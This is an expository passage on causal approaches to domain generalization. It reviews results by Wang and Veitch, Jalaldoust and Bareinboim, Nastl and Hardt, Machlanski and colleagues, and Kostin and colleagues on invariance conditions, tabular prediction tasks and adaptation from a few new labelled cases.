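*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reproduces later DomainBed results in which models are chosen using data from the training environments. On coloured digits with reversed colours, ordinary training was right in 10.0% of cases and invariant risk minimisation in 10.2%, far below the 66.9% originally reported for the latter. In the training environments, a classifier that uses only colour is right in about 85% of cases, while one that uses only shape can reach at most 75%, so choosing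 models by their accuracy there favours colour. Leaving out one of the two training environments would not help, because colour is right in at least 80% of cases in each. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also blames misleading correlations in the validation data for much of the decline in reported results.

Unlike the coloured digits, most of these datasets have environments that change what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to an image, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note. With enough data, ordinary training can then find a rule that works in every environment.

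### Which independence to require

Other methods require the representation Φ(X) to be independent of E, either unconditionally or given Y. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, show that the right condition depends on the graph.

They consider latent factors, such as the lighting in a clinic, that affect the image but not the disease. A hidden common cause associates these factors with Y, and its distribution changes between environments. For example, staff may leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, and this habit may differ between clinics. The stable features are the parts of X that the lighting does not affect. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of graphs fit this description, and derive a condition that the stable features satisfy in each:

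| Graph | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes the stable features | A retinal disease damages the blood vessels visible in a photograph | Φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| The stable features cause Y, and other features are effects of Y or share causes with it | Medical tests measure both causes and effects of a disease | Y ⊥ E given Φ(X) |
| The stable features and the changing hidden cause both affect Y | A review's content and readers' cheerfulness affect whether someone finds it helpful | Φ(X) ⊥ E |

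Each condition can do harm under another graph:

- **Φ(X) ⊥ E.** If the retinal disease is more common in one clinic, damaged vessels are more common there too. The condition then excludes the feature that the classifier needs.
- **Φ(X) ⊥ E given Y.** In the hospital example, let exposure have variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another. Among patients with severity 1, mean exposure is 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The condition therefore excludes exposure, the only cause of severity.
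- **Y ⊥ E given Φ(X).** This condition excludes the earlier disease test, which works identically everywhere, because the probability of disease given its result depends on how common the disease is.

Wang and Veitch demonstrate the last problem with the two-bit version of the coloured digits. They vary the share of positive labels from 10% to 90% across four training environments, with the label causing both bits. IRMv1 learned to predict a positive label only when shape and colour both indicated one. That rule is 42.5% accurate in their test environment, where colour is reversed. When they reweighted the data to make both labels equally common in every environment, IRMv1 used only shape and reached the optimal accuracy of 75%.

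They then reversed the arrow between shape and label. IRMv1 reached 75% without reweighting, and the reweighted version predicted 0 for every input. Researchers routinely balance labels, but doing so changes which causal structure the method suits. In the original experiment both labels were equally common in every environment, so either direction of the arrow fitted the data.

The causal direction between an image and its label can be hard to establish even when the subject is familiar. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast labels that people assign by looking at an image, where the image causes the label, with X-ray labels taken from biopsy results, where the tumour affects both the X-ray and the label.

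A representation can satisfy the right condition without being stable, because unstable features may satisfy it too. A stable representation also does not always make a good predictor. In the review example, the relation between content and helpfulness may itself change from one kind of product to another. If Y causes the stable features, the error of a predictor based on them can change only when the frequencies of Y change, and methods for label shift can correct for that.

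Data augmentation avoids the choice between conditions. Researchers alter the images, for instance by changing their brightness, and train the network to give the same answer for the original and altered versions. Wang and Veitch prove that this yields the best stable predictor under all three graphs if the alterations affect only the unstable factors and cover all their possible values. In practice, researchers seldom know all these factors, and a seemingly harmless alteration can change the label. Changing a bird's colour, for example, may turn it into a different species in the picture.

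### Learning without environment labels

Many datasets do not record where each case came from. The makers of the standard digit dataset deliberately mixed writers between the training and test sets, which discarded information about what stays the same across writers.

This information may be impossible to recover without further assumptions. Suppose that, in the pooled data, two bits each agree with Y in 80% of cases and are independent given Y. The data may come from two equally large environments, where the first bit agrees with Y in 80% of cases in both, while the second agrees in 90% of cases in one and 70% in the other. The two bits' roles could also be swapped. The pooled data have the same distribution either way, so no algorithm can determine from them which bit is stable.

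An analyst could assume that ordinary training relies mainly on unstable features, train a classifier in the ordinary way, and treat the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong as two environments. If this classifier used only colour in the original coloured digits, colour would agree with the label in every case in the first group and in none in the second, while shape would agree in 75% of both. A search for invariance would then correctly select shape.

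The same procedure fails in the example of Kamath and colleagues, where shape is the stronger signal. If the ordinary classifier uses only shape, shape is always right in one group and always wrong in the other. Colour agrees with the label equally often in both groups, so the search would select colour.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ask what a predictor must satisfy to be optimal in every environment. They assume that X determines the distribution of Y given the stable features, and that the training environments together cover all values of those features. A predictor must then be optimal in each training environment. Any one of these additional conditions is enough to make it optimal everywhere:

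- The representation depends only on the stable features.
- The training environments cover every combination of stable and unstable features, such as each animal on each background.
- The predictor remains optimal after every alteration of the data that preserves the stable features.

With few training environments, an analyst cannot verify the additional conditions. Vuong and colleagues therefore emphasise another necessary condition, that the representation must keep all the information X contains about the stable features. Methods that force representations from different environments to look alike may discard some of this information. They argue that this is one reason such methods often fail to beat ordinary training, and that combining several networks helps because it preserves more information.

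Their graph has no arrow from Y to the unstable features. Once the stable features are known, the background adds no information about the label, so the best predictor in each training environment can also be the best everywhere. The coloured digits violate this assumption because colour depends on the randomly flipped label. The best predictor in each of their training environments uses colour, so a predictor based on shape alone does not meet the requirement of being optimal in training. The analysis therefore applies best when X nearly determines the label, which is also when ordinary training is most likely to succeed.

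### Editing pretrained representations

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim drop the assumption that some representation has an invariant relationship with Y. In their graph, a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, X also affects Y, and environments differ in the distribution of U. Their example is a set of panels whose members answer moral questions. U describes a member's values, which influence both the questions they choose to answer and the answers they give. For a question x,

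$$P^e(Y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_u P^e(u \mid x)\,P(Y = 1 \mid x, u).$$

The first factor, which describes who is likely to have answered the question, may change between panels, but the second, which describes how such a person answers, stays fixed.

The data determine the sum but not the factors in each term. If 55% of a panel answer yes, half may be of a type that says yes 90% of the time and half of a type that says yes 20% of the time, or three-quarters may be of a type that says yes 60% of the time and the rest of a type that says yes 40% of the time. If everyone in a new panel belongs to the first type, the share of yes answers is 90% under the first explanation and 60% under the second. The method therefore searches for a predictor that does well under every explanation that fits the training data.

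To make the search manageable, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim start from a pretrained network that turns each input into a vector φ. They assume that simple functions of A_eᵀφ and Dᵀφ give the first and second factors, where A_e and D are matrices and only A_e depends on the environment. They then look for a matrix L such that A_eᵀL is the identity matrix for every environment and DᵀL = 0. An edit, which they call a transplant, moves a vector from environment e to environment e′:

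$$\varphi' = \varphi + L\,(A_e - A_{e'})^\top \varphi.$$

Multiplying by Dᵀ gives Dᵀφ′ = Dᵀφ, so the second factor does not change. Multiplying by A_{e′}ᵀ gives A_{e′}ᵀφ′ = A_eᵀφ, so the first factor is the same for the edited vector in the new environment as for the original vector in the old one. The original label distribution therefore still applies to the edited vector. By varying the matrices, an adversary can generate many plausible new environments. The classifier then trains against the worst of them, as in the Causal Robust Optimization algorithm for partial transportability.

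The guarantee is also like that algorithm's, but it relies on the further assumption that every edited vector corresponds to some real input in the other environment. The researchers can check this approximately between training environments but not for a new one. If every edited vector is within a small distance of a real input, the lowest achievable worst-case risk rises at most in proportion to that distance.

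They tested the method under DomainBed's rules, using only the training environments to choose settings. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, it was right in 76.0% of cases, close to the 75% expected from shape alone, while none of the 14 competing methods exceeded 10.5%. The user must choose the number of hidden types, but the error in the reversed environment stayed low for any number up to 113 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 128.

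The differences were much smaller on photographs and drawings. These are the average percentages of correct predictions on two DomainBed datasets, PACS and Office-Home, each with four styles of image as environments:

| Dataset | Transplants | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Office-Home | 69.3 | 68.7 |

Ordinary training reached 85.5% on PACS, so the transplants gave no advantage there. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that switching from photographs to sketches may also change how shape relates to category, which would violate the assumption that the second factor stays fixed.

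## Whether causal predictors do better in real new environments

The DomainBed comparison showed how hard it is to beat ordinary training on images. But image datasets do not record the causal variables, so such comparisons test both whether a method can find invariant features and whether those features help in new environments. Tables with named covariates, such as age and education, allow a more direct test. A researcher can use existing knowledge to choose the probable causes of the target, train one predictor on them and another on all the covariates, and compare the two predictors in a new environment.

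### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran this test on 16 yes-or-no targets in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They classified the covariates using published research and, for intensive care, the advice of a medical practitioner:

- **Causal** covariates almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
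- **Arguably causal** covariates include all the causal ones, along with those whose effect on the target is uncertain or may run in both directions.
- **Anticausal** covariates are almost certainly effects of the target.

For diabetes, the causal covariates are sex, education, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Weight and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis may change how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal.

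The table shows six of the tasks, with the number of covariates in each set:

| Target | What distinguishes the environments | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | US region (tested on New England) | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | education (tested on people without a high school diploma) | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | US region (tested on the South) | 54 | 36 | 8 |
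| Diabetes | race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | body mass index (tested on overweight or obese people) | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | type of insurance (tested on Medicare patients) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of covariates, Nastl and Hardt trained tree-based methods, neural networks and several methods for robust prediction. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them using held-out data from the training environments. The main comparison covered 42,000 trained models.

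In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all covariates had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, up to statistical error. Predictors that used the arguably causal covariates also did at least as well as those that used only the causal ones in every task. The differences vary greatly in size. In the plots, accuracies in the new environment span only about one percentage point for diabetes, even including a predictor that gives everyone the same answer, compared with about 20 points for income.

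Using all covariates did not make accuracy fall more in the new environment either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all covariates than with the causal ones. It fell less with the causal covariates only for death in hospital, where the predictor always gave the more common answer. In 15 tasks, the drops with all covariates and with the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable.

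The strictly causal sets are a poor approximation of the parents of Y. For income, they contain only age, sex, race and place of birth. They leave out education and occupation because income may also affect them. In seven tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they probably contain more of the parents, although they may also contain some effects of Y.

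In the eight tasks with enough training environments, no causal learning method, including invariant risk minimisation, did better than standard methods using the arguably causal covariates. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one parent in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which builds a graph from independence tests, did so in four of 14. For diabetes, the PC algorithm returned high blood pressure as a parent, but Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect.

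Five tasks had anticausal covariates. Models using only these covariates predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding the anticausal covariates to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

### Possible explanations

These results do not contradict the theorem that the causal predictor minimises the worst-case risk, because each task has only one new environment, which need not be the worst case. At least five explanations are possible, and they predict different things:

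| Explanation | What it predicts | Do the robustness checks address it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shifts are mild | Using all covariates is more accurate, even if some relationships change a little | Only in simulations |
| Some parents are missing | Covariates associated with the missing parents help in the new environment | Partly |
| The mechanism of Y changes | The distribution of Y given its parents differs between environments | No |
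| Some covariates are in the wrong class | A corrected causal set predicts better than all covariates | Yes, for single mistakes |
| Some non-causal covariates are stable | Removing them lowers accuracy in the new environment | Yes |

To check for mistakes in the classification, Nastl and Hardt removed causal covariates one at a time and added single covariates to the arguably causal sets. They also tried 500 random subsets of the covariates in each of 14 tasks. With one exception, no subset did significantly better in the new environment than all covariates. The random search tested few of the possible subsets, since the income task alone has about 8 million, and the check on single covariates would not reveal several mistakes at once.

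The exception was predicting whether pupils at a new school would solve an exercise in an online learning tool. All the subsets that did better left out the skill that the exercise tests, which is almost certainly a cause of success. According to the appendices of *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new one. Leaving out the skill may have helped because the new school's exercises test skills that were rare in training, so a predictor that uses the skill has to extrapolate. Since these subsets omit a likely cause, their better results don't support causal predictors.

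Nastl and Hardt also removed non-causal covariates one at a time. Accuracy in the new environment fell significantly without some of them, such as marital status for predicting income and state of residence for predicting high blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt suggest that both covariates contain information about people's social and economic position. This fits two of the explanations, because a covariate can be useful because it stands in for a missing parent.

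The simulations shifted the target, the covariates or hidden common causes by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all covariates gave the best accuracy except when there was a strong shift in the target's effects alone. Mild shifts are therefore a plausible explanation, but the simulations do not measure how strong the shifts were in the 16 real tasks.

The larger drop in accuracy for causal predictors can occur even if every mechanism except that of exposure, including the mechanism of Y, stays fixed. Suppose that in every hospital 10% of people with low exposure and 40% of those with high exposure have a disease. The best prediction from exposure alone is that everyone is healthy. This is right for 84% of patients in a hospital where 80% have low exposure, and for 66% where only 20% do. If the hospitals also have a test that is right for 95% of ill people and 95%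 of healthy people, predictions that follow its result are 95% accurate in both, even though the result is an effect of the disease rather than a cause.

Nastl and Hardt offer a related theoretical explanation. They argue that if environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates, as in covariate shift, but it can fail if they depend on Y, as in label shift.

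### Concept shift in the causal covariates

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the covariates labelled causal were often not stable. They marked the causal and arguably causal covariates on Nastl and Hardt's own plots of concept shift, without taking new measurements. The plots covered income, public health coverage and voting, three tasks with especially large gaps between causal predictors and predictors using all covariates.

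Several of the largest shifts were in covariates classed as causal, including race and place of birth for income, and age, cognitive difficulty and vision difficulty for public health coverage. Many non-causal covariates had little or no concept shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification is wrong or that there are hidden common causes. They find it unsurprising that stable non-causal covariates improved prediction.

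These plots are weaker evidence about mechanisms than they may appear. They give a separate value for each covariate, but under the theory, the distribution of Y is stable given all its parents together. If a value describes only the relation between Y and one covariate, it can be large even when the mechanism of Y is fixed, because Y's other parents may have a different distribution in the new environment.

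The mechanism itself may also change. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists do not expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. The effect of race or place of birth on income may also vary between regions. To distinguish a changed mechanism from a missing parent, one would have to record that parent and check whether the difference disappears.

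Noisy measurement can also make a relationship shift. Machlanski and colleagues note that a cause recorded with a lot of noise may be a poor predictor. It may also be unstable. If two hospitals both measure exposure with an error of variance 1, the slope of severity on measured exposure is 0.5 at the one where true exposure has variance 1 and 0.8 at the one where it has variance 4, even though the distribution of severity given true exposure is the same at both.

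Machlanski and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment with the equation

$$Y = aX + s\,b^\top R + N,$$

where X is the causal covariate, R contains the non-causal ones and N is standard normal noise. They trained linear regressions on data with s = 1. On new data with s = 1, the regression using all covariates was better, and with s = −1 the causal one was better. If the covariates are independent with variance 1 and b has length 1, the expected errors with unlimited training data are:

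| Predictor | s = 1 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 2 | 2 |
| X and R | 1 | 5 |

The experiment illustrates the theory but provides no evidence that such reversals happen in real data. The equation is also hard to interpret as a causal model. If it is the mechanism of Y, then R contains causes of Y, and changing s changes that mechanism. R is non-causal only if the equation describes an association rather than a mechanism.

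The reply defends the theory as a conditional statement, which Nastl and Hardt never disputed. Like the reply, they conclude that the theory's assumptions probably fail in these datasets. The reply does not support the practical recommendation to predict from causes, because it contains no real dataset where doing so worked better. The concept shift plots also would not have helped an analyst choose a predictor beforehand, since measuring concept shift requires values of Y from the new environment.

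Nastl and Hardt mention two medical examples where causal reasoning may help. In the first, researchers used hospital records to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low risk of death in the records, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. The prediction would fail for patients kept at home, who would not receive that care. Choosing only covariates that affect the target would not prevent this mistake, since asthma affects the risk of death. The predictor must also account for treatment, which affects that risk too.

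The second example resembles the scanner problem. Researchers trained predictors on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its record system in 2008, predictors that used the raw records became much less accurate. The accuracy of predictors that used clinical concepts, which experts had created by grouping different measurements of the same quantity, remained fairly stable. The grouping may have worked because it removed differences in recording, even if the concepts were not all causes of the target.

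### Using a few labelled cases from the new environment

An analyst who can observe Y for a few cases in the new environment does not have to choose a predictor in advance. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how much causal knowledge helps in this situation. They assume the analyst has plenty of old data and a list of covariate sets that may be invariant. For each set, the analyst fits a linear regression to the old data and uses it as a candidate predictor.

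Their example has two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer:

$$Y := X_1 + X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 := Y + N_3, \qquad X_4 := Y + N_4.$$

The causes and noises are independent with variance 1. A new environment adds t to X1, X2 and X3 through their own mechanisms, but leaves the mechanism of X4 unchanged. These are the errors there of predictors fitted to unlimited old data:

| Covariates | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
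|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| X1 and X2 (the parents) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2 and X4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

Using all covariates is best until t reaches about 1.2, and using only the parents is never best. Invariant causal prediction would select the first row, X1 alone, if the training environments differed only in X1, because X1 would then be the only variable shared by all the invariant sets. X1 is a true parent, but predicting from it alone is risky because X2 shifts in the new environment.

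To choose a predictor, Kostin and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Split the new cases into two halves and fit an ordinary regression to the first half.
2. Keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to that regression's. If there are none, use the regression itself.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into an average designed to predict about as well as the best of them.
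4. Discard candidates whose predictions are far from this average, and repeat the last two steps until the list stops shrinking. If a round would discard every candidate, use the one closest to the average.

Let n be the number of new cases, d the number of covariates and m the number of old cases. The excess risk of a predictor is the difference between its error and that of the best linear predictor for the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the procedure's excess risk is at most

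$$\min\left\{ C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\alpha)}{n},\ \ \epsilon^* + \Delta_{\max} + 3r(m) \right\}.$$

The first term is the usual guarantee for a regression fitted only to the new cases, where C is a constant. In the second, ε* is the excess risk of the best candidate, and r(m) is the added risk from having limited old data. Δ_max is the largest gap in risk between the best candidate and any other that the procedure may fail to reject. It is zero if every other candidate is clearly worse.

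The guarantee requires bounded variables, non-redundant covariates, and a minimum n roughly proportional to d. Beyond that minimum, greater accuracy does not require a larger n if the list includes a very good candidate that is clearly better than the rest. Ordinary regression needs about d/ε new cases to reach an excess risk of ε.

A matching lower bound applies to every method. Suppose two candidates have risks that differ by Δ. If n is below a certain constant divided by Δ, then for every method there are environments in which its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability, even with unlimited old data. A small gap is hard to detect, but failing to detect it adds little risk.

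Large shifts make it easier to choose among candidate predictors. In linear models where environments add disturbances to the covariates, the risk of a non-invariant set generally grows with t², while that of an invariant set stays fixed. About log(number of candidates)/t² new cases are then enough to reject the unstable predictors, provided that n also exceeds its minimum.

Simulations of the skin cancer example showed the same pattern. The procedure chose the predictor with all covariates when the shift was small, and the one with X1, X2 and X4 when it was large. Moderate shifts were the hardest. With four new cases, the procedure often did worse than the invariant predictor, especially when it started from a longer list of subsets. With eight cases, its error was much closer to that of the invariant predictor. When the shift was large, the procedure chose correctly even from a list of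 all 16 subsets.

Causal knowledge is therefore most valuable when there is a lot of old data, the shift is large, and there are too few new cases to fit a good regression. It helps by shortening the list of candidate subsets. Nine covariates have 512 subsets, and the natural logarithm of 512 is 6.2, compared with 0.7 for a list of two. For d covariates the logarithm is about 0.7d, so choosing among all subsets can require about as many new cases as fitting a new regression, unless the procedure quickly rejects most of them.

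Knowing the full graph and which mechanisms may change does not always shorten the list of subsets that might predict best. Kostin and colleagues give an example where all d covariates are effects of Y and any of their mechanisms may change. Every non-empty subset then predicts best in some new environment. In another example, all but one of the covariates are parents of Y, and only the remaining one's mechanism can change. A list that is sure to contain the best subset must still include more than half of all subsets.

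### Tests with known physical interventions

In the 16 tabular tasks, nobody knows exactly which mechanisms differ. The Causal Chambers are devices built to provide real data without this uncertainty. One is a tunnel with a controllable light source, polarising filters and light sensors. Researchers can change one component at a time, and the physics of the tunnel provides the causal graph.

Kostin and colleagues predicted one sensor's reading from other measurements. They trained on 10,000 observations from each of three environments. One was the tunnel's normal state, and in the other two they intervened on variables that they hid from the predictors. In the new environment, a different intervention caused a strong shift. The regression fitted to all the old data had the largest error there, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The adaptive procedure needed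 few new cases to reach a low error. As the number of cases grew, it also did better than choosing the candidate with the smallest error on them.

So methods based on invariance can beat a pooled regression on real measurements. But the researchers tested one strong intervention in a system whose mechanisms they could control, which fits the theory's assumptions better than comparing incomes across regions does.

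In a second experiment, they predicted the brightness of the light source from photographs taken inside the tunnel. A pretrained network turned each image into 512 numbers, and the training environments differed in the camera's aperture and shutter speed. Invariant risk minimisation, ordinary training and training for the worst environment produced very similar predictors, all with high errors in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to too little variety among the training environments and to the flexibility of the pretrained features. Their procedure started from 21 such predictors, trained on different combinations of environments. As the number of new cases grew, it was the only method that successfully moved from the best of these predictors to a new regression.

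They also applied the procedure to gene perturbation data, where invariant causal prediction accepted no set of covariates, even when they used only some of the environments. They suspect that hidden genes and nonlinear relationships are responsible. The procedure therefore had no causal knowledge to rule out any subsets of covariates and had to start from all 512.
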